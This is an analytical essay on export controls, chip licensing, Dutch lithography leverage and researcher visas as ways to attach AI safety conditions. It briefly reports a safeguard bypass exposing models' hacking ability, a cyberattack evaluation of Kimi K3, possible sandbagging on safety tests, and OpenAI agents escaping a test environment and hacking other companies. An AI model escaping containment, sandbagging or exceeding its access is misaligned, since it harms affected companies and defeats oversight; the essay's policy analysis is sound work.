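The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the other terms in January. Applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China would no longer face a presumption of refusal if the exporter certified that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and that shipments to China would be at most half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its users, and the exporter had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.

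An independent laboratory also had to test each shipment before it left the United States. The laboratory checked that the chips' speed and memory were within the licence's limits, and did not assess safety.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its 25%. Charging for exports is legally awkward because the Constitution forbids export taxes and the export control statute bars fees for licence applications. In the same week as the new rule, Trump put a 25% import tariff on such chips. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them on the way in.

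### The November 2026 rule

These terms covered only chips that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, was written to stop this. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI.

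A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will give companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. The bureau decides applications case by case and exempts recommendation systems such as those of online shops.

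The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Running at 40% of top speed, these would take under six weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The rule allows the training of modest models but makes frontier training very slow.

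Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites are networked to work as one, and that the control also applies to changes of use. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence then, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, whereas in 1978 the United States gave its nuclear customers two years to adjust to new terms.

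The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file the required reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud provider that files these reports can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one, however good its security is. The exemption does not cover rentals to Chinese companies above the threshold.

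Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The bureau can also put the people and companies involved on its blacklist, the Entity List. Announcing penalties in advance is sensible, since Miller's nuclear evidence suggests that threats work best before anyone has misbehaved. But the bureau promises only to "consider" these measures and does not say how much evasion a government must allow to count as tolerating it, so a government that wants to comply would find it hard to know when it had done enough.

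### What the conditions have in common

The table sorts the conditions into five groups. Security conditions protect chips and models from theft or tampering, and diversion conditions keep them from forbidden buyers and uses. Revenue conditions bring money, investment or chip supply to the United States. Political alignment conditions concern a buyer's relations with the United States and China, or its conduct towards its own citizens. Model safety conditions would cover testing, safeguards and accident reports.

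| Condition | Rule or deal | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on each middle-tier country's chips, doubled for governments that reach an agreement | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Political alignment |
| Minimum share of computing power in the US and allied countries | AI Diffusion Rule | Political alignment |
| Guards, staff vetting and yearly security certification | AI Diffusion Rule | Security |
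| Protected weights, and limits on where companies train and store the strongest closed models | AI Diffusion Rule | Security |
| Chip counts, no transfers to Chinese entities, no ties to certain militaries | AI Diffusion Rule | Diversion |
| No reliance on Chinese AI chips, disclosure of Chinese investors | AI Diffusion Rule | Political alignment |
| No use for repression or human rights abuses | AI Diffusion Rule | Political alignment |
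| Sale of Chinese investments and removal of Huawei equipment | G42 deal, 2024 | Political alignment |
| Investment in American data centres | UAE partnership, 2025 | Revenue |
| Unpublished security and reporting terms | Gulf licences, 2025 | Security |
| Share of 15%, later 25%, for the US government | Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Revenue |
| American orders first, and a limit on volume | H200 rule, 2026 | Revenue |
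| Screening and listing of remote users | H200 rule | Diversion |
| Laboratory test of the chips | H200 rule | Diversion |
| Licence to supply data centres that rent to Chinese companies above the threshold | November 2026 rule | Diversion |
| Licence for five more countries, with US companies excluded | November 2026 rule | Diversion |
| Checks on chip designers by the factories that make and package their chips | 2025 rule, tightened in 2026 | Diversion |

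None of these conditions is in the model safety group. The last row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which now requires a factory to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The ban on repression comes nearest to a safety condition because it restricts what people do with AI, but a company could obey it and still release an untested model. Weight protection also helps safety, though its main aim is to stop theft. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, described the AI Diffusion Rule as offering access in return for "safety and security mitigations", but the text of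 the conditions supports only the security part. Companies did have to report incidents within 30 days, but the incidents were thefts, losses and tampering during chip shipments. The Gulf licences might contain an unpublished safety term, though nothing in the government's description of them suggests one.

### Whether a licence could include safety terms

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the bureau to control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. It does not list the safety of AI models as a ground. But the bureau justifies the November rule by arguing that rented chips could train models that help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the same reasoning would apply to a requirement to test models for those abilities. A requirement to report ordinary accidents, or to protect children who use a chatbot, would be much harder to defend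 as national security, as it would be under the WTO's security exception.

An administration could add a safety condition to export rules quickly, because these rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first. The same exemption would let the next administration remove the condition just as easily, as happened with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

A bigger difficulty is that the buyer of the chips is often not the company developing the models. G42 and Humain run data centres for other companies, so a promise from them to "test models" would cover only their own. The licence would have to make them pass the condition on to their customers. For example, a data centre could refuse to rent a developer more than 760 H200s until it received a test report from an approved laboratory. Operators already have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, so asking for one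 more document would add little work.

The AI Diffusion Rule included a better starting point for safety conditions. It required approved companies to get the bureau's permission to train the most advanced closed models outside allied countries, and the bureau could have made outside testing a condition of that permission. The November rule removed the controls on model weights that this requirement depended on.

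The bureau has no obvious ability to judge a safety test, but it could use two existing arrangements. The H200 rule requires testing laboratories to have American headquarters, relevant expertise and no financial interest in the sale, and similar criteria could apply to laboratories that evaluate models. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In July 2026 this centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, one week after its release. A quick check for dangerous abilities is therefore practical, at least for models that outsiders can use. A foreign developer might still refuse to let an American government agency examine its unreleased models, so buyers would probably prefer a jointly approved laboratory.

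Political will looks like the main obstacle to safety conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Their purpose was to stop Chinese companies from evading existing controls, and a safety test does not help with that. Washington has so far asked buyers for investment and a break with Huawei, and safety terms would have to compete with those requests.

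### Chips that enforce the terms

Once a chip has left the country, an export licence gives the seller little control over it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a way to increase that control by building a security processor into each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm facts about what the chip had done, block work that broke agreed rules, or disable the chip if the seller did not renew its operating licence.

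This would give the seller of a chip some of the continuing control that a cloud provider has. It could greatly raise p, the chance that the holder detects and punishes a breach, because the holder could restrict a buyer's existing chips as well as its next order. But an operating licence would also raise q. A buyer would have to trust the seller never to switch off its chips over an unrelated dispute, and Chinese suppliers could advertise chips that the seller cannot switch off.

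Aarne and Petrie's study is mainly about trust. Existing commercial security features are cheap to adapt but were not built to resist governments. Buyers might also suspect hidden weaknesses, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted some in two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the security processor together, or that each bloc could build its own and every chip could carry both. The chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. To prevent cheating, an international body would monitor the factories and keep a register of AI chips without the mechanism.

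Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they picked one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered chips, but less than 10% with 100. Random checks are therefore good at catching a state that wants a large secret cluster but poor at catching one that wants to steal a model, which might take only a single compromised chip.

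The hardware could help more with proving that a safety test took place than with judging the test. A chip might confirm that a developer ran a particular test program on a particular model before release. People would still have to work out whether the program tested for the right things and whether the model deliberately did badly. The mechanism would also apply only to chips built with it, so a developer could keep using older chips until they became too slow to compete. The idea is for chips supplied over the next decade, and the November rule does not require it.

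### Cutting off finished models

In June 2026 the United States applied the same export powers to AI models made with the chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered foreign citizens living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

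The department reportedly acted because a way round the safeguards had exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

This is the clearest case so far of American export controls leading to a change in a model's safeguards. It shows that export licences can legally be used to influence model safety, although lawyers noted that remote use of American software had not usually counted as an export. But the government published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it demanded the tighter safeguards or Anthropic offered them. The controls also unfairly harmed businesses abroad, which lost tools in the middle of their work because of a fault they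 had not caused and could not fix.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such cut-offs push allies towards other suppliers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal for years and kept the power to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

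The comparison supports the claim that allies will look for alternatives, but also suggests that finding them takes time, since Galileo did not start service until 2016. Training its own frontier model would be even harder for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems.

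A faster way out is to download a Chinese open-weight model, which no American order can switch off. The July assessment of Kimi K3, one such model, gives some idea of how good this substitute is. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

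An ally that switches to a published Chinese model gives up some capability in exchange for a model it can keep using. The Chinese model may also have weaker safeguards, so a cut-off meant to reduce the danger from one American model could leave more people using a less safe one. China could also stop publishing its best models, so this substitute is not guaranteed.

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would lower q, and it would work better for both sides if it listed the reasons the supplier could withdraw a model. One reason could be a failed safety test, in which case users would get notice and the developer would have a set period to fix the problem.

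## Interviews on Dutch leverage over lithography machines

The United States cannot enforce its chip rules alone, because some of the machines that chip factories need come from its allies, and the most important is made in the Netherlands. Former officials' accounts of Dutch talks with Washington suggest that the Netherlands had little control even over its own exports, although it should be better placed than any other smaller state to set safety terms for AI inputs.

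### Why ASML is so hard to replace

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. It projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, hardening some parts and softening others. The factory washes off the soft parts, etches the exposed surface with a corrosive chemical, removes the rest of the coating, and starts again on the next layer.

Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and make the newer generations, which include the best AI chips.

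ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has one competitor in DUV immersion machines, Nikon of Japan. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, puts the price of an EUV machine at $150 million to $400 million and its part count at over 100,000. The machine produces EUV light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make.

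ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' factories, because some of the maintenance takes skills that people learn only by doing it. A buyer therefore still needs ASML after the sale, more than a buyer of chips needs the chipmaker. Canon has long worked on a rival method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but it has not solved the problem of stamps wearing out. China reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by the end of 2025.

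### The talks of 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose export rules on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too". For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan put that claim to senior former US and Dutch officials who had been involved in the negotiations over export rules. The paper defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions. The talks concerned DUV immersion machines because ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China.

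- In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chip-making equipment and asked its allies to do the same.
- In January 2023 the two governments reached an unpublished deal to limit exports of DUV immersion machines to China.
- In June 2023 the Dutch government published a rule requiring licences for machines that line up each layer of a chip to within 1.50 nanometres of the one below. This covered ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models. Enforcement began in September.
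- In October 2023 the United States required its own licences for less precise machines, up to 2.4 nanometres, if they contained any American parts and were going to factories that made advanced chips. This covered at least two older ASML models.
- In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those older models under its own licences, and the American requirement no longer applied to them.
- In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

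Several of these events suggest that the Dutch had leverage. The Dutch government would not have acted when it did without American pressure, since 70% of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines in 2024 were to China. Yet Washington restricted its own companies first, which hurt the equipment maker Lam Research most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called this a "down payment". The restrictions also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

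The Dutch also gained time by giving ASML licences in September 2023 to keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

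Dylan thinks the evidence for leverage is weaker than it looks. Washington would not have restricted American companies unless it expected the restrictions to slow Chinese chip production. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. American officials objected when they learned of the new licences, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked those for the two most advanced models.

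The dispute over the licences is a warning for anyone designing conditions on AI inputs. The deal was secret, and a former American official recalled that the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood". The Dutch government was also surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China, though it had issued the licences itself. A government will struggle to enforce terms on buyers if it doesn't track its own exporter's sales.

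The strongest evidence concerns Washington's decision not to use the foreign direct product rule from the start, though it could have. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The officials said they held back mainly because of President Biden's commitment to alliances. They also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and many wished they had moved faster.

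Former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to an ally rather than caution, but it would be odd for all of them to omit a threat that had worried them. The Netherlands does not seem to have threatened to withhold machines, so the talks did not show how Washington would have responded if it had.

### American parts in Dutch machines

Dylan explains that ASML itself depends on the United States. ASML builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which paid for early research on the technology. The light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut. The chips inside the machines come from American designers who use American software.

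Because of these links, the foreign direct product rule can apply to the machines. If the Dutch stopped delivering EUV machines, they could badly damage the American chip industry, but they would also wreck ASML's business. Washington could then retaliate through finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a smaller state has leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions.

- It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
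- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the smaller state.
- It can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

The Netherlands met only the condition about replacement. The condition about relative cost doesn't seem quite right, though, because each government weighs its own losses against its own gains. Suppose a halt in deliveries would cost the United States $10 billion and the Netherlands $5 billion, and the Dutch demand that American developers accept outside testing. The Netherlands would meet the condition, but if the extra safety is worth only $1 billion to the Dutch, Washington has little reason to believe they would accept a $5 billion loss to get it.

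A small state may find it harder to make a believable threat over AI safety than over its own trade or security because, as with carbon cuts, most of the benefit of safer AI would go to people in other countries.

van Veen (2024), in *Small state influence in high stakes games*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, studied the same talks through official documents and ministers' press interviews. She found that every Dutch change of policy followed an American one, but her verdict is kinder to The Hague. Ministers had used their technical knowledge to limit the controls to the most advanced machines, and China had not retaliated. She finished in January 2024, however, and by that September the Dutch rules covered older machines too.

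Both works study a single case. Dylan's post previews a longer paper and does not give the number of people interviewed. The dispute was also about sales to China, which Washington saw as a matter of national security. Washington might resist a modest safety request from an ally less strongly, but the interviews can't show whether it would.

### A second dispute over the same machines

In 2026 the Netherlands faced more pressure and less goodwill from the United States. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chip-making equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would cover more DUV machines than the current rules. Press estimates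 of China's share of ASML's revenue range from about a fifth to nearly a third.

*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying the country "will not be dictated to". The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, and the prime minister announced a direct appeal to Congress. The reports describe this lobbying but do not mention any threat to withhold machines from American customers. In June, while it was lobbying against the bill, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains.

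Lobbying may still delay the U.S. bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said that Congress might not consider it until 2027. If it passes, the Dutch will also have less to bargain with in China, because they will no longer be able to offer to keep servicing a factory's machines in return for a promise. ASML's finance chief argues that limits on sales make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster, though he has an obvious commercial interest in saying so.

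### What allied law allows

A government that wanted to set a safety condition would also need the legal power to do so. CSIS compares four kinds of export control. List-based controls cover named goods, end-user controls cover named buyers, end-use controls cover unlisted goods meant for certain purposes, and services controls cover what a country's people and companies do to help others. The table adds control over goods made abroad.

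| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add goods to its own control list | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes | Only through sanctions | Yes, but more narrowly |
| Control unlisted goods by purpose | Weapons, military use and advanced chip-making | Mainly weapons and military use | Weapons and military use |
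| Control services | Weapons of mass destruction, interpreted to include advanced chip-making in China | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only, under export law |
| Control goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No | No |

Every ally in the table could therefore require a licence for chips or chip-making machines. The Netherlands did this in 2023 under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rule does not name China, so a safety condition could take the same form and apply to every buyer.

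The permitted reasons would limit what the condition could require, much as national security does in American law. Public security could plausibly justify requiring tests for dangerous abilities but not reports of ordinary accidents, and human rights might justify terms on surveillance.

The condition would also have to pass through several companies before it reached an AI developer. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips for NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's chips go to data centres that may rent them to developers. The Dutch government could ask TSMC to promise that its AI chips would go only to developers with outside test reports. But Dutch law does not cover chips made with Dutch machines, so the only penalty would be to refuse TSMC its next machine because a developer it doesn't deal with directly had tested carelessly. Taiwan could apply the condition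 closer to the developers by licensing the chips themselves.

Companies can also avoid controls that don't apply abroad by moving production there. When Japan required licences for chip-making chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Agreeing on an international list would be slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on goods with military and civilian uses, needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and adding an item can take three years.

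CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will made the Dutch and Japanese slow to act. It concludes only that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the delay, since both governments used powers they already had. Legal powers may not be the main obstacle to a safety condition either. A government could probably make a chip licence conditional on a test for dangerous abilities under existing law, but none of the five governments has shown much sign of wanting to.

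### A coalition of smaller states

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that smaller allied states pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to the best AI models. These chokepoints could include Dutch lithography, German optics, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese chip manufacturing.

Pooling would help with two of Dylan's conditions. The United States could not switch from ASML's DUV machines to Nikon's if Japan also refused to sell, and members could share the cost. Pooling would also address a problem van Veen found. The Netherlands was isolated within the EU because other EU countries had no company like ASML and little reason to anger China.

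A coalition would have more trouble withstanding retaliation. South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, and Taiwan relies heavily on American support. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which favours a coalition of such states, says Washington might put conditions on its chip exports, threaten tariffs or use its security relationships to discourage members. Noetra, a Japanese AI project that Brookings suggests building on, plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA chips. Brookings therefore advises members to build up their own capacity and buy from each other rather than use lithography or memory as leverage.

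Pax Silica could make a separate coalition harder to form. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described membership in Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Its main target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group of allies.

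The coalition's aims also matter, because a coalition formed to get access to AI models would be tempted to drop its safety demands in exchange for better access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that pooling works best when members face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline.

The United States and its allies faced a longer test of supplier discipline during the Cold War, when they controlled technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A safety coalition would do better to keep its list short, perhaps just EUV machines and the chips for very large clusters.

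Smaller states would probably achieve more in a coalition that included the United States. American law covers goods made abroad, while theirs does not, and they would not face American retaliation. Forethought, a research group, similarly suggests that middle powers should help the United States and bargain with it, since it needs them to compete with China. They could ask it to hold its own developers to the tests required of foreign buyers. The October 2022 export controls are a modest precedent, because American companies accepted limits before Dutch and Japanese ones did.

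## Researchers as a scarce input

AI developers depend on people who know how to train large models, as chipmakers depend on ASML's engineers as well as its machines. A state could refuse work visas to the foreign hires of companies that skip outside safety tests, or fund only laboratories that undergo them. Governments already use visas, travel limits and grants to influence where AI researchers work, but mostly to protect secrets or win talent from rivals.

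### Where leading researchers train and work

The most useful data come from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of the Paulson Institute in the United States, recorded where a sample of its authors took their first degrees and where they worked, in 2019 (675 authors) and again in 2022. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from the 2025 conference, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with the earlier ones, most of which appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

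| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

Conference authors differ somewhat from the people who build the most capable models. Chinese academics often need conference papers to be promoted, while many leading American researchers work in labs that publish little. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that those who moved to industry published less. The table therefore probably understates the American position in frontier training.

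Two countries employ about 69% of these authors, but that concentration doesn't create a chokepoint. The United States could not cut off China's researchers, since most of them trained and work in China. No single institution has a position like ASML's, either. Tsinghua University in Beijing, the largest source of authors in 2025, taught only 4% of them as undergraduates.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, shows that some developers need little foreign training. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 53.5% had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

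### Visas and foreign staff

Visas are useful to a holder only if researchers want to come. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked in the United States. By late 2025, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three had moved elsewhere. American institutions seem to keep most of the researchers they already have, despite years of visa delays, proposed bans on Chinese students and espionage prosecutions that often collapsed.

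Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data on AI authors and inventors outside China to measure net movement to the United States. The 12-month average fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford's online summary, *Research and Development* (2026), describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of people moving to the United States. But the measure subtracts departures from arrivals, so part of the drop could come from more people leaving.

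Neither study isolates the effect of visa rules, and China's AI industry was becoming more attractive over the same years. One case that is easier to trace is Purdue University, which withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after American lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The best evidence on visas and jobs concerns skilled workers in general. The economist Britta Glennon found that after the United States cut its quota of H-1B visas for skilled workers in 2004, multinational companies that relied on those visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China.

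That result matters here because a company could respond to a safety condition in the same way. Most of the legal process for imposing one already exists. An American employer that wants an H-1B worker files the petition itself and has to promise to pay the going wage. In Britain, employers need a licence to sponsor foreign workers, and the Home Office can revoke it if they break the immigration rules. Either government could add a current safety certificate to its requirements, and checking for one would take minutes.

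Suppose the company in the earlier example recruits 200 researchers a year from abroad, each worth $1 million a year more to it than the best local candidate. Losing all of these visas would cost it $200 million in the first year, less than the $300 million that testing and slower releases cost. In the second year it would be missing 400 researchers and lose $400 million, so it would have a reason to comply. But if half of them could do the same work in a Toronto office, it would lose only $200 million that year.

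If a company skipped a safety test, the condition might also force researchers who had nothing to do with it to leave the country. A fairer rule would block only new visa petitions and give existing staff time to find another employer, though the penalty would then take effect more slowly.

Governments also limit what foreign staff may see. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also covered the company's foreign employees, but it was in force too briefly to show whether such a rule would drive people away.

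Limits on a country's own citizens have had a faster effect. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Like the visa rules, this restriction was aimed at security and applied regardless of an employer's safety practices.

### China's exit restrictions

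China has gone further by restricting travel abroad. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. State companies and some academics had already been subject to such rules for years.

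The reports rely on anonymous sources, and the government has not published a list of those affected. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* says that officials choose people for their strategic value, not their seniority or employer. In September the restrictions reportedly grew to cover the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the restrictions are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether they affect every restricted person's family.

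A separate public regulation, State Council Order 841, took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control rules on goods or technology and may have endangered industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, point out that a person's job or employer is not enough on its own to justify an exit ban, and that the order does not create a general system of exit approval. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore be based on some other authority or on informal pressure.

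The written safeguards may offer little protection in practice. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but not in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation. The order's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but this one has no fixed limit. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

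No one has yet measured well how the restrictions have changed where people go. The share of Chinese graduates who stayed in China had already reached 68% in 2025, before the approvals began, so the restrictions cannot explain that rise. They could even backfire. Bloomberg, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), suggested that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important.

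A safety version of the exit ban would be a bad idea even if it worked. It would keep careless researchers working for the same careless employers. International human rights law also protects the right to leave any country, including one's own, with only limited exceptions. States have no comparable obligation to admit foreign workers, which is one reason visa conditions are easier to defend.

### Research funding with terms

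Governments can also pay people to move or to stay. China's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The Economist's interviews suggest that jobs, interesting work and family also mattered, so it is unclear how much of the rise the plan caused.

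After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises this case as a possible model for steering AI experts away from dangerous work. There is some evidence that it helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but that those with Western grants were less willing. The survey measured stated intentions and did not track where the scientists went.

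The best precedent for a safety condition comes from biology. An American institution that receives even a modest grant from the National Institutes of Health for research on recombinant DNA must set up a biosafety committee and follow the agency's safety guidelines in all such research, including projects that others pay for.

An AI agency could copy this rule for universities, but it would reach few frontier models. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. The paper also reports that researchers increasingly work for large established firms. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, which covers 150,000 computer scientists, found a similar shift towards top technology companies between 2005 and 2020. A company that can pay such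 salaries won't change its testing to get a research grant.

### What employees can withhold

The same concentration also gives the employees of a few companies some leverage. On 28 July 2026, staff at several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

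The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If about 10,000 people can contribute to frontier research, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues estimate, and every signatory is one of them, then 13% of those people signed. The share may be lower because some signatories probably are not researchers.

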